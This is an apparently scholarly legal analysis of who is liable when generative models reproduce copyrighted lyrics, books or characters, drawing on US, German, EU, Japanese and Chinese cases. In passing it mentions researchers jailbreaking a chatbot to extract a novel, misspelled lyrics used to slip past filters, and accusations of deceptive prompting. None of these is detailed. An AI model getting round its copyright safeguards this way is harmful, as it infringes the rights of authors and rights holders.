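### Why a model does not fit

The strongest reason to treat the company as the maker of the copy is that a generative model can return a work the user does not have, whereas a photocopier copies only what the customer puts on the glass. In Shane's case, the user did not know he was asking for the work the model returned.

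The fact that a user didn't supply the work isn't enough on its own to show that the user didn't make the copy. Cablevision's customers didn't supply the programs they recorded either, and the Second Circuit still treated them as the makers. But they chose a particular program and knew what they would get, while Shane asked for nothing more specific than a love song.

But nobody at Anthropic picked "Love Story" for Shane. A developer typically assembles millions of works without considering most of them individually, and the model generates each token partly at random. Unlike a video-on-demand company, which can list its films, a developer may not know which works its model has memorized. When Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025, they called its image generator a "virtual vending machine". That comparison works for a user who asks for a character by name, but a model's user cannot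 see what it contains, as a vending machine's customer can.

Shane made the copy if the test is who pressed the button, but Anthropic has the better claim to be the maker if the test is who determined the content, because its training data and training process are the only reason the lyrics resemble an existing song. The button test made sense for a recorder because pressing the button also determined what the machine would record, whereas a prompt for a love song starts the model but determines very little of what it writes.

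The answer should therefore depend on the prompt. If Shane pasted in all the lyrics of "Love Story" and told Claude to repeat them, he would be using Claude as a photocopier. If he gave only the title and asked for the lyrics, he would choose the work and the company would supply it, much as with video on demand.

### Four possible answers

Lee and colleagues write that the direct infringer could be the user, the service, both or neither. They leave the choice to the courts and focus on its consequences.

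Under the literal rule in *Cartoon Network*, the user makes the copy. This is harsh on Shane, who would infringe as soon as the lyrics appeared, before he could check them. Copyright owners would also need evidence of what other users received. They usually produce their evidence by prompting the model themselves, but an owner cannot infringe its own copyright, so those outputs would be lawful copies.

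Treating the company that runs the model as the one who makes the copy suits generic requests, where the user contributes least. But applying that rule to every prompt would make the company directly liable even to someone who had spent hours defeating its safeguards.

The user and the company can both be responsible for the same copy, just as a customer who orders an illegal copy and the shop employee who makes it can both be responsible. This seems a natural answer when a user asks for a famous lyric by name and the company's model has memorized it.

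A court could find that neither Shane nor Anthropic caused this copy in the sense the law requires, because Shane did not choose the song and Anthropic merely ran an automatic system. Nobody would then be liable for the output, since secondary liability requires someone else's direct infringement. The owner could still sue over the training copies or over Shane's upload to YouTube. If Shane had kept the lyrics to himself, only the claim over the training copies would remain.

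If courts consider the user in one case and the company in another, they could find that neither made the copy. Each finding is plausible by itself, but together they would mean that no one made it, which courts may not intend. This would be an odd result, because a human songwriter who produced the same lyrics from a forgotten memory would be liable. Courts can avoid it by deciding whether the user or the company had more influence over the content, instead of asking whether each did enough on its own.

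### GEMA v OpenAI: requests that name a song

The Munich court has ruled twice on who was responsible for outputs, and both times it held the company responsible. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on November 11, 2025, GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine German songs using simple prompts. OpenAI argued that the user who enters a prompt produces the output and is responsible for it.

The court disagreed. OpenAI had chosen the lyrics and trained its models on them, and it was responsible for the models' architecture and for what they memorized. The models had therefore determined the content of the answers.

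The ruling depends on the fact that the lyrics came from the model, because the user's prompt identified the song by title but did not include its words. It does not depend on the user's ignorance, since a person who asks for a song's lyrics by title knows which work he wants.

### GEMA v Suno: lyrics in, melody out

In *GEMA v Suno*, GEMA entered each song's lyrics, title and a musical style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young", but nothing about the melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. It repeated each prompt unchanged: 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", 14 for "Daddy Cool", 12 for "Forever Young", 8 for "Rasputin" and 4 for "Mambo No. 5". It then submitted the clearest match for each song.

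Suno argued that GEMA alone was responsible for the results. It said that no output exists without a prompt, and that GEMA had given the model as much information about the originals as it could. It added that the service was not meant for pasting in existing lyrics, which its terms prohibited. Suno also argued that GEMA's deliberate action broke the causal link between the model and the recordings, and that merely providing software does not make a company the infringer.

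Munich Regional Court I considered two rights separately, one of which was the right to communicate a work to the public, which EU law harmonizes. A company that only helps others communicate a work is liable only if it meets additional conditions, including playing a central role and acting deliberately. The court held that these conditions did not apply to Suno because it communicated the songs directly. Suno offered access to a model that contained the songs, and the prompts left the model to determine the content.

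The court added that Suno would have met the additional conditions anyway. Researchers had shown in 2021 that outsiders could extract training data from neural networks, and people had posted tutorials on YouTube explaining how to make covers of favorite songs with Suno. The company did not need to know about the six songs in particular.

The other right was reproduction. To decide who had made the copies, the court applied principles that German law borrows from criminal law on perpetrators and accomplices. Under these principles, the maker of a copy is the person who technically brings it about and controls the process. Copies of the recordings existed on servers in Germany and in the working memory of users' devices. The court attributed both to Suno, reasoning that Suno kept control when users entered simple, open-ended prompts, and that users did not become the makers merely by starting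 the process.

German courts have faced a question similar to the one in *Cartoon Network*. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has treated the user of an online service that records internet radio as the maker of the recordings, even though the company provides the equipment. The Munich judges accepted that rule but said that Suno's model "is not a recording device". They also refused Suno the protection that EU law gives hosting companies, because the outputs were Suno's own content.

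### Was the prompt really open-ended?

Suno's point about causation is true but proves little. The recording required the prompt, but the same prompt would have produced a different tune without the training. Since both were necessary, a court needs some further reason to choose between the user and the company. The Munich judges sensibly asked where the music came from, and GEMA had supplied none of it in its prompts.

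The court also gave a good answer to the argument about repeated attempts. Entering the same prompt again does not steer the model, because the input, the parameters and the probabilities all stay the same. GEMA chose the closest recording only after the model had generated it.

Calling the prompts open-ended is less convincing. A title and full lyrics clearly identify the song the user has in mind, and according to the judgment, Suno's system uses titles, genres and lyrics to retrieve the patterns it has learned. The prompts left only the music open. The tutorials help to show that Suno knew about the problem. But they also suggest that some users paste in lyrics because they want the original tune, which makes those users more like Cablevision's customer than like Shane.

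None of this would necessarily have changed the result, since the court could have called the prompts specific and still held that Suno supplied the melody. But it would then have had to explain why a user who deliberately seeks out a song shares none of the responsibility for the copy. The court went from finding that the company was in control to finding that the user was not, with little discussion of whether both could be.

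Suno both trained and ran the model, so the court did not have to decide which role mattered more. Most of the court's reasons concern the training data, the architecture and the memorization, which a company that only runs someone else's model does not control.

### The court's remark on American law

The Munich judges also said that Suno's contribution to the outputs amounted to direct infringement under American law. They gave the same reasons as under German law and cited a treatise by the copyright scholar Paul Goldstein.

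This remark carries little weight as a statement of American law, because GEMA's American claim covered only the training copies. The outputs were only evidence in the fair use analysis. Suno had objected that outputs requested by the copyright owner's representatives cannot infringe. The court replied that the American decisions Suno cited did not support this, and that GEMA was not suing over the outputs under American law.

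An American court could reach the same conclusion, but it would first have to address *Cartoon Network*. On a literal reading of that case, GEMA made the recordings, because it entered the prompts and identified the song it wanted, and Suno's system responded automatically, without any employee making a decision.

The standard in *Zillow* is more favorable to GEMA. Suno selected the recordings it trained on, and training a model on them goes well beyond the general operation of a website. Suno could reply that it gathered millions of recordings without singling out "Forever Young", just as Cablevision chose channels and not programs. The comparison is imperfect because Cablevision passed on programs that broadcasters had scheduled, while Suno collected the songs itself and built a product from them. I expect many American judges, though not all, would find that difference important, and the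 answer could well depend on whether the case arose in New York or California.

That uncertainty matters more in the United States than it would in Germany, because an American copyright owner who loses on this point can rely only on the narrowed rules of secondary liability.

### Prompts that dictate the result

The Munich court left open what happens when a user provokes an infringing output by repeatedly changing the input to push the output in a chosen direction, or by otherwise dictating the content. It said that the company might then lose control of the copying to the user.

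Suno's service allows several kinds of prompt that could qualify. Users can upload sample recordings, so someone could upload "Forever Young" and ask for something as close to it as possible. That user would supply the melody, which GEMA's prompts did not, and the model would then look more like a recording device. Someone who misspelled lyrics to get past a filter would also be manipulating the service, but the melody would still come from the company's model, so the court's reasons would support conflicting answers.

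Text raises a similar difficulty. When Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial chatbots, one model returned nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* after they jailbroke it. The researchers provoked that result, but they supplied only the book's opening words. A court would blame the user if it asked who manipulated the system, but the company if it asked who supplied the content.

Neither Munich ruling was final when the court delivered it. GEMA can enforce the four prohibitions against Suno during an appeal if it provides security of €150,000 for each.

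### The Advocate General's answer

In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian court asked the EU's highest court whether a chatbot provider makes a reproduction when a user's prompt matches or refers to a press publication and the chatbot's response contains some or all of that publication (Covington, *CJEU receives questions on copyright rules applying to AI chatbot*, 2025).

The user in that case had asked Gemini to summarize an article on the website balatonkornyeke.hu about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Bonadio (2026) points out in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that the prompt asked for that specific article, not just for information about the singer.

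According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if either the infringing use is inherent in the provider's business model or the provider has not taken suitable measures to counter such uses credibly and effectively. Neither condition depends on the wording of the user's prompt, which was central to both Munich rulings.

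The second condition closely resembles one the Court of Justice set for video platforms in 2021, in a case about music that users had uploaded to YouTube. The Munich judges thought such conditions applied only to companies with an indirect role, and that Suno's role was direct. If the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's test and extends it to memorized works, a company with good safeguards might avoid responsibility for an output that would make it liable in Munich. Suno says it now has filters against copyrighted lyrics and a procedure for removing infringing songs. GEMA says these measures weren't in place when it sued.

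The test may not extend that far, because the case concerns articles that Gemini retrieved from the web while answering. A company that retrieves articles chooses to build its answers from them. It can exclude a publisher's site or compare each answer with the article before showing it to the user. Using news sites to answer questions about the news could easily count as inherent in the business. Reproducing a memorized song is more often an accident that the company would prefer to avoid, so the company's responsibility would probably depend on its safeguards.

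Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the claim also rests on the right EU law gives press publishers, not on copyright. That right covers the same two acts, reproducing a work and making it available to the public, so an answer about who performs them could also apply to copyright.

The question of who is responsible arises only if an answer infringes. Szpunar would require the answer to reuse the article's form of expression recognizably, to the point that the reader no longer needs the original. He would generally find that a chatbot makes articles available to the public only if it does this systematically. The Munich judges accepted a lower frequency, finding that Suno communicated the songs to the public even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close match.

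Like Company may not meet Szpunar's standard. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the dispute as being about partially identical text, and Bonadio says that Gemini accurately summarized the article's key information. But Rijo reports that Szpunar found statements in Gemini's summary that had no basis in the article, such as a description of a special pool 25 meters long and 5 meters deep. Szpunar thought that this example probably did not infringe. The judges, who are not bound by his opinion, could therefore decide the case without settling who is responsible for a chatbot's answers.

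### Japan starts with the user

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs takes the opposite starting point from the Munich court. Its guidance, *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024), treats the user who generates and uses an infringing output as the infringer in principle. The company that developed or provides the system can also be responsible, depending on how the system behaves and what the company has done about it:

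- A company is more likely to be the infringer if its system frequently produces infringing outputs.
- The same is true if it knows that its system is likely to produce them and does nothing to prevent it.
- It is less likely to be the infringer if it has taken effective preventive measures, or if infringing outputs are rare even when users try to obtain them.

The guidance does not bind courts, but it builds on the established idea in Japanese law that someone can make a copy without physically operating the machine. In the *Rokuraku II* case (2011), a company ran recorders in Japan that let customers abroad record Japanese television. The customers chose the programs and gave the commands, as Cablevision's customers did. But Japan's Supreme Court held that a company in that position makes the copies if it controls the equipment and feeds the broadcasts into it, because the customers could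 record nothing without that contribution.

A Japanese court that followed *Rokuraku II* closely might therefore hold an AI company responsible more readily than the guidance suggests, since a user can't obtain a memorized work without the developer's training. The guidance instead considers how often copying occurs and what is done to prevent it, which is close to Szpunar's test. Under the guidance, if Shane had no reason to know of the song, its owner could stop him from using the lyrics but could not claim damages, because Japanese law requires intent or negligence for damages.

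### The four kinds of prompt compared

The table gives the likely maker of an infringing output. The American column is a prediction. The EU column assumes that the Court of Justice follows Szpunar and applies his test to memorized works as well as retrieved ones. "Company" means one that trained and runs the model. The table does not cover what a user does with the output afterwards.

| Prompt | United States | Germany (Munich rulings) | EU (Szpunar's test) | Japan (agency guidance) |
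| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic request | Unsettled; strongest case for the company, but "neither" is possible | Company | Company, if its safeguards are inadequate | User; also the company if such outputs are frequent or it did nothing to prevent them |
| Names the work | Unsettled; user under the button rule, company or both if supplying the content counts | Company | Company, if the use is inherent in its business or its safeguards are inadequate | User; also the company on the same conditions |
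| Supplies part of the work | User, if the prompt contains most of what the output copies; otherwise unsettled | Company, if the model supplies the part at issue; open if the prompt dictates it | Company, on the same conditions | User; also the company on the same conditions |
| Designed to defeat safeguards | Probably the user | Open; possibly the user | Probably not the company, if its safeguards were credible and effective | User; probably not the company if infringing outputs are otherwise rare |

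## When does a company answer for copies that its users make?

If a court decides that Shane made the copy on his screen, the song's owner can hold Anthropic responsible only through secondary liability. Since March 2026, American law has made that difficult unless the company encouraged copying, built a service with little use besides copying, or profited from infringement it had the power to stop. Chinese courts ask whether the company took reasonable care, which is easier for an owner to contest.

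### Contributory and vicarious liability

The Supreme Court first held a company liable for contributing to copyright infringement in 1911, in a case about a silent film of *Ben-Hur*, as the law professor Tyler Ochoa recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). The producer had sold the film to distributors and did not show it to the public itself, but it was liable for the screenings because it had advertised the film for that use. The Court added that a seller is not responsible for a buyer's misuse of an ordinary product merely because it knew the misuse was possible.

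*Sony v. Universal* (1984) applied similar reasoning to the home video recorder. Universal and Disney argued that Sony was liable for its customers' taping. By five votes to four, the Court held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. The recorder met this test because some copyright owners, including the major sports leagues, did not mind viewers recording their broadcasts, and because recording a program to watch later was fair use even without permission.

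The file-sharing companies in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) relied on that rule, since people could also use their software to share files lawfully. The Court ruled against them anyway because other evidence showed that they wanted users to infringe. They had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that lost a copyright case. They had made no attempt to filter out protected files, and they sold advertising, so their income grew with use of the software. The Court said that failing to filter would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

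A company is vicariously liable when it has control over the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The Ninth Circuit found that Napster had that control because it could search its index for infringing files and bar the users who shared them.

| Theory | What the owner must prove, besides a user's infringement | A chatbot or image generator that would probably qualify |
| --- | --- | --- |
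| Inducement | The company actively encouraged infringement | An app that advertises itself as a way to read paywalled articles for free |
| Service tailored to infringement | The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use | A model fine-tuned only to recite one living novelist's books |
| Vicarious liability | The company could supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement | A service that charges extra for songs that closely copy current hits, and reviews each one |

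A general-purpose chatbot fits the first two rows badly. It has countless lawful uses, and its deployer usually forbids infringement in its terms.

### Cox v. Sony

Lower courts used to hold a company contributorily liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule to online services that knew specific infringing material was available on their systems and could have taken simple measures against it but did not.

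*Cox v. Sony* seems to have ended that approach. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox's policy was to warn and suspend subscribers, and it could terminate them after 13 notices. It terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings had ended 98% of the infringement the notices identified.

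The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox on March 25, 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, an owner can show this intent in only two ways: the provider encouraged users to infringe, or it offered a service "tailored to that infringement". Cox had done neither, because it discouraged infringement and internet access plainly has other uses. Thomas wrote that a provider is not contributorily liable merely because it knew about infringement and failed to do enough about it.

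Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to these two forms. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, which requires intent that courts can sometimes infer from what a defendant knew. For example, if someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the other person will shoot somebody, a court can infer that they intended the shooting. Cox knew far less, because a notice identified only a connection, which might belong to a household, a coffee shop or a university, and Cox could not tell who was using it.

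That distinction would matter a great deal for a chatbot. The deployer receives each request, generates the answer and usually knows which account asked. If a user asked for the full text of a new novel every evening and got it, the deployer would have the information that Cox lacked. On Sotomayor's approach, an owner could argue that a deployer who knew this and carried on intended to help the user infringe. On the majority's approach, the owner would still need evidence that the deployer encouraged infringement or that its service had no substantial lawful use.

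Ochoa criticizes the majority for ignoring a related difference between products and services. Sony had no further dealings with buyers of its recorders, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with its users and can end it. The criticism is persuasive, and more so for AI companies than for Cox, because they produce the material as well as deliver it. But the majority wrote its rule for "the provider of a service", and a lower court would have to read those words narrowly to exclude chatbot companies.

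### What knowledge still does

Suppose a music publisher writes to tell a deployer that its chatbot gives the complete lyrics of a certain song to anyone who asks, and the deployer ignores the letter. Before *Cox*, that letter would have been central to a contributory infringement case. Now, if the users make the copies, it proves little by itself. Ochoa also reads *Cox* to mean that even knowledge of specific infringing files does not amount to inducement without some affirmative step to promote infringement.

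Ignoring the letter could still make the infringement willful, and so raise the maximum award, if a court found that the deployer made the copies itself. The letter could also support a case for inducement if the deployer had, for example, advertised the chatbot as a free lyrics service.

Vicarious liability formally survives, because the Supreme Court considered only the contributory claim. AI companies may be more exposed to it than Cox was, because they can block a prompt, change an answer or close an account. That control is closer to Napster's control over its index than to Cox's control over an internet connection.

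A direct financial benefit would be harder to prove. In *Cox*, the appeals court found none, because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether they infringed or not, and the record companies had no evidence that the chance to infringe attracted customers. A $20 monthly chatbot subscription looks similar. When a business pays for a model by the amount of text it generates, an infringing lyric adds slightly to the bill, but an original lyric of the same length would add just as much. Copyright owners would have a stronger case if they had evidence that people subscribe to get protected works.

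Copyright owners have been retreating from secondary claims since the decision. The Supreme Court told an appeals court to reconsider a similar ruling against Grande, another internet provider. In July, a group of music publishers dropped their contributory infringement suit against the social network X, according to Mealey's *X, Music Publishers Dismiss Induced Infringement Claims In Wake Of Cox* (2026). Ochoa leaves open whether lower courts will follow the ruling literally or find ways around it. He notes that one court distinguished it within weeks, on grounds he considers tenuous.

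### The New York Times's prompts

The *New York Times* brought its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, when knowledge of users' infringement still counted toward liability. It argued that if ChatGPT's users made the infringing copies, the two companies had knowingly helped them.

The *Times* got its evidence from its own prompts, many of which supplied the opening of an article. In a motion filed in February 2024, OpenAI accused the newspaper of paying someone to hack its products. It said the *Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its results, exploited a bug, and used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. It also said that normal people do not use ChatGPT this way. The *Times* replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

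A secondary claim requires, above all, a user who infringed, and neither description identifies one. The newspaper's prompts show what the model could return, but a copyright owner cannot infringe its own rights, and few readers who already have the start of an article would ask a chatbot to finish it. If OpenAI is right about ordinary use, users may have committed few direct infringements to which it could have contributed. But the number of attempts doesn't affect the claim that OpenAI itself made copies, including any stored in the model.

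In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York let the contributory infringement claim proceed because the newspaper had plausibly alleged that users infringed and that the companies knew or had reason to know it. At that stage a court assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not establish how anyone actually used ChatGPT. OpenAI's records may provide better evidence. In January 2026, Stein upheld an order requiring the company to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

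Since Stein's ruling, *Cox* has rejected tests like "knew or had reason to know," so the *Times* would now have to prove inducement or a tailored service to win on this claim. Ordinary conversations containing long passages of its articles would help more with its other claims, because they would show copying and perhaps harm to its market. By March 2026, the court had moved the last summary judgment briefs to November 6 and had not set a hearing, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

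### Concord v. Anthropic

The music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of about 500 songs. In one example from their complaint, Claude was asked for the lyrics of Katy Perry's "Roar" and returned a nearly identical copy. In another, it was asked to write a song about the death of Buddy Holly and returned lines from Don McLean's "American Pie". The second request names no existing song and is much like Shane's.

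Anthropic and the publishers settled part of their dispute in an agreement that the court approved in January 2025. Anthropic promised to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics on its current models, to apply them to new ones, and to investigate promptly if the publishers reported that the safeguards had failed. It did not admit infringement. Judge Eumi Lee then refused to order Anthropic to stop using the lyrics while the case continued, finding the request too broad and unnecessary to prevent irreparable harm, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

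#### What Anthropic knew about its users

In a separate order on March 26, 2025, Lee dismissed the claims for contributory and vicarious infringement but let the publishers try again. The publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might prompt Claude for their lyrics. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025) explains that both claims failed because the publishers had not identified a specific infringement by someone else. The contributory claim also failed because they had not shown that Anthropic knew of such an infringement. Lee accepted, however, that they had adequately alleged a direct financial benefit.

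The amended complaint relied on Anthropic's safeguards, which the company had begun to build before the lawsuit. According to a second Loeb & Loeb note, also titled *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the publishers alleged that the safeguards let Anthropic analyze users' prompts and Claude's answers, and so alerted it when Claude produced protected material. Lee thought one could plausibly infer from this that Anthropic knew what its users were doing, and allowed both claims to proceed in October 2025.

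The inference is reasonable if the system flagged particular songs in particular conversations, but weak if it rests only on the existence of a filter, since a company can install one against a risk it foresees without learning of any instance. Lee did not have to decide which was true, because she was ruling only on the complaint.

Under the test that *Cox* replaced, a safeguard could help to prove that a company knew about infringement and was therefore liable. A safeguard now helps to show that the company discouraged infringement, as Cox's warnings did.

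#### The publishers drop their secondary claims

On March 23, 2026, two days before the *Cox* decision, the publishers asked Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs, and that neither was fair use (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)). Within a month, they dropped their secondary liability claims, contributory and vicarious, with prejudice, which would prevent them from bringing those claims again (Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026)).

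Anthropic at first refused to consent to the withdrawal and asked Lee to rule on the claims instead. She replied in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026) that a notice can end a whole lawsuit but not individual claims. The publishers therefore needed either Anthropic's agreement or permission to amend their complaint. Wieduwilt's *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling* treats the withdrawal as complete by the following month.

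The publishers gave no reason in the notice. *Cox* is an obvious explanation for dropping the contributory claim, because nobody had suggested that Claude had no use except infringement or that Anthropic urged people to copy lyrics. It is a weaker explanation for dropping the vicarious claim, because the Court did not change the law on vicarious liability. The publishers may have doubted that they could prove enough infringement by real users, or they may have preferred to present Anthropic consistently as the party that made the copies.

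Either way, they now have no fallback if Lee decides that the user makes the copy. A company can benefit from arguing both that its users are the direct infringers and that it never intended them to infringe.

#### The October hearings

Lee heard arguments on October 21, 2026, mostly about fair use. The publishers' lawyer said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months and could crowd out human songwriters, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). That figure measures demand for AI-written lyrics, not copies of existing ones. Lee asked how Claude's ability to write lyrics showed that demand for the publishers' own songs was under threat. Anthropic's lawyer said the publishers had identified no specific harm.

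Lee also suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and wondered how to "slice and dice" the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing on October 30, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue.

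Much of the case could depend on which category the outputs fall into. A complete copy of "Roar" is hard to defend as fair use. A new song with a line from "American Pie" is easier to defend, and a wholly original song may copy nothing protected, though the publishers argue that it still competes with them. Lee did not rule on October 21, and her remarks at the two hearings conflict, so they are a poor guide to the result.

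#### The separate suit over 20,000 songs

The same publishers filed another lawsuit in January 2026, against Anthropic and two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. It mainly concerns how Anthropic acquired its data. The publishers allege that the defendants used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download books of lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026). The publishers also claimed that Anthropic was vicariously liable for its users' infringement. They withdrew that claim after *Cox*, though Wieduwilt reports that in this case they kept the right to bring it again.

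On November 4, 2026, Lee dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs against Anthropic and Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend them (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). The ruling may be narrower than it sounds, because neither defendant's motion attacked the claim that Anthropic infringed by training on the songs. Anthropic had asked Lee to dismiss only the claims about outputs and about the removal of copyright information, and Amodei had challenged the claim that he was directly liable for the downloads (PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting*, 2026). The dismissal also did not decide the older case over 499 songs.

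The music company BMG has raised the issue of outputs again in a third suit before Lee. Anthropic has asked her to dismiss the part of BMG's direct infringement claim that covers lyrics produced by newer Claude models, and the hearing is on February 24, 2027 (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026)).

### The Ultraman cases in China

Chinese law holds an online service responsible if it knew or should have known that its users were infringing and did not take the necessary measures. Two courts have considered what an AI service should do, both in cases about the Japanese superhero Ultraman.

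In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against the operator of a website that generated images through another company's model. Users supplied only text, and a request for a picture of Ultraman produced images that kept the character's distinctive features. The court held the operator directly liable for infringing the rights to reproduce and adapt the character, but it awarded damages because the operator had not taken enough care. It found that the operator should have given rightsholders a way to complain, warned users about infringement and labeled its images as AI-generated.

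The court ordered the operator to block prompts, for instance by filtering keywords, so that ordinary requests about Ultraman would no longer produce infringing pictures. It refused to order the operator to remove Ultraman from the training data because the operator had not trained the model. It awarded damages of 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400.

The Hangzhou Internet Court held in 2024 that users of a platform were the direct infringers and that the platform had contributed to their infringement. The platform let users upload images and train a LoRA, a small add-on that makes an image model good at drawing one subject. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained add-ons on them and shared the add-ons, so that anyone on the platform could generate the character.

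The platform did not know about these users, but the court thought it should have. Ultraman is famous, the add-ons were easy to see on the site, the platform earned money from the service, and it could have taken effective steps to prevent the infringement. The court ordered it to stop and pay 30,000 yuan, and that December a higher court in Hangzhou upheld the decision.

The two rulings are consistent with holding a company responsible for what it supplies. The operator whose model produced the image was the infringer, while the platform whose users supplied it was liable only for failing to act. But under *Cox*, the Hangzhou platform would probably not be contributorily liable in the United States. The case against it is weaker than the one against Cox, because Cox actually knew of the infringement and the platform only should have known. A tool for training a model on one's own pictures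 also has many lawful uses. An American copyright owner would have to show that the platform deliberately promoted the Ultraman add-ons, or sue for vicarious liability.

The awards were small, so the orders probably mattered more to the companies than the money. A keyword filter works for a character with a distinctive name, but it would not have helped the owner of the song in Shane's case, because his prompt did not mention the song.

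### Why hosting safe harbors fit poorly

When Shane posts his recording, YouTube has protection that Anthropic probably lacks. Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, part of a 1998 law called the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), contains four safe harbors for online services. The one for hosting covers material that a service stores at a user's direction. To qualify, YouTube must meet several conditions:

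- It does not know that the particular recording infringes, and is not aware of facts that make this apparent. If it finds out, it removes the recording quickly.
- It does not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
- It responds quickly when a copyright owner sends a notice.
- It has a reasonable policy of terminating repeat infringers.

YouTube does not have to search for infringing videos. If it meets the conditions, it owes no damages for Shane's upload, whether the owner alleges direct, contributory or vicarious infringement.

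Claude's answer to Shane is different because the model generated the lyrics, and Shane did not give them to Anthropic to store. The other safe harbors do not fit well either. The one for internet access protects a company that passes on other people's material without changing it, the one for caching covers temporary copies of material that others put online, and the one for search tools covers links to infringing pages. A chatbot that links to an article might qualify for the link, but not for text from the article that it repeats in its answer.

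The notice-and-removal procedure also suits AI models poorly. A notice to YouTube identifies a recording at a known address, and removing the recording solves the problem until someone uploads it again. If one answer were deleted from Shane's account, the model could still give the same lyrics to the next person. The song's owner would probably not know about the answer, because it appeared in a private conversation.

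The safe harbor could still protect part of an AI company's business. A service that stores images users upload, or add-ons they publish like those in the Hangzhou case, holds material that users supplied and that the service can remove. Pictures that users generate on the site and then display in a public gallery are a harder case. The user directs the storage, but the company's model made the picture, and the safe harbor would not cover making it.

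Sotomayor warned that *Cox* would make the safe harbor obsolete for internet providers, because they would no longer need protection from liability for their users' acts. Ochoa thinks hosting companies should keep following the takedown rules, because they can still face direct and vicarious claims. An AI company's greatest legal risk is also direct liability, for outputs that a court treats as the company's own copies, which the safe harbor is least likely to cover.

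The European Union's hosting rule has the same limitation. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a company that stores information provided by its users, as long as it does not know of illegal content or removes it promptly once it finds out. Suno invoked this rule in Munich. According to Simmons & Simmons, the court rejected the defence because Suno played an active part in offering the model and generating the songs, rather than just providing neutral technical infrastructure.

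GEMA had typed in the lyrics, so they were arguably information from a user, but its claim concerned the music. The case for applying Article 6 would be stronger if a user uploaded a recording for Suno to store, at least for the stored file.

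## Who bears the loss when one company builds on another's model?

The Guangzhou court ordered a website operator to filter prompts for Ultraman but did not order it to change the training data, because another company had trained the model. Many AI products are likewise run by one company on a model trained by another, so several companies can contribute to one infringing output while each controls only part of the process. Contracts between them often determine who ultimately pays.

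### One jingle and four companies

Suppose a developer trains a language model on text that includes the lyrics of an obscure song. A second company fine-tunes the model on advertising copy, and a third builds the result into a marketing app. A hotel chain subscribes to the app. One of its employees asks the app for a summer jingle and gets a verse of the song. She doesn't recognize the verse and publishes it in an online advertisement.

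| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it could be liable for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The original training data; prompts and outputs only if it runs the model | The data and training; filters only if it runs the model | Training copies; the output, if a court treats the developer as its maker |
| Fine-tuner | The data it adds, and the weights if it has downloaded them | How the model behaves after further training | Copies of works it adds; a model that it passes on, if the model counts as a copy |
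| App company | Its users' prompts and the app's answers | The app's instructions and filters, and which model it uses | The output, as its maker or for encouraging users to infringe |
| Hotel chain | The prompt and the jingle | Whether to publish, and in what form | The advertisement |

The hotel chain's liability is the clearest. Its employee published the verse as part of her job, so the chain is directly liable for the advertisement, just as Shane is for his upload.

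The other three are harder to place because none of them has all the information. The app company can read the jingle but has no copy of the song to compare it with, while the developer has the song somewhere in its data but may never see the jingle. Lee and colleagues divide the making of an output into eight stages and conclude that copyright concerns cannot be confined to any one of them.

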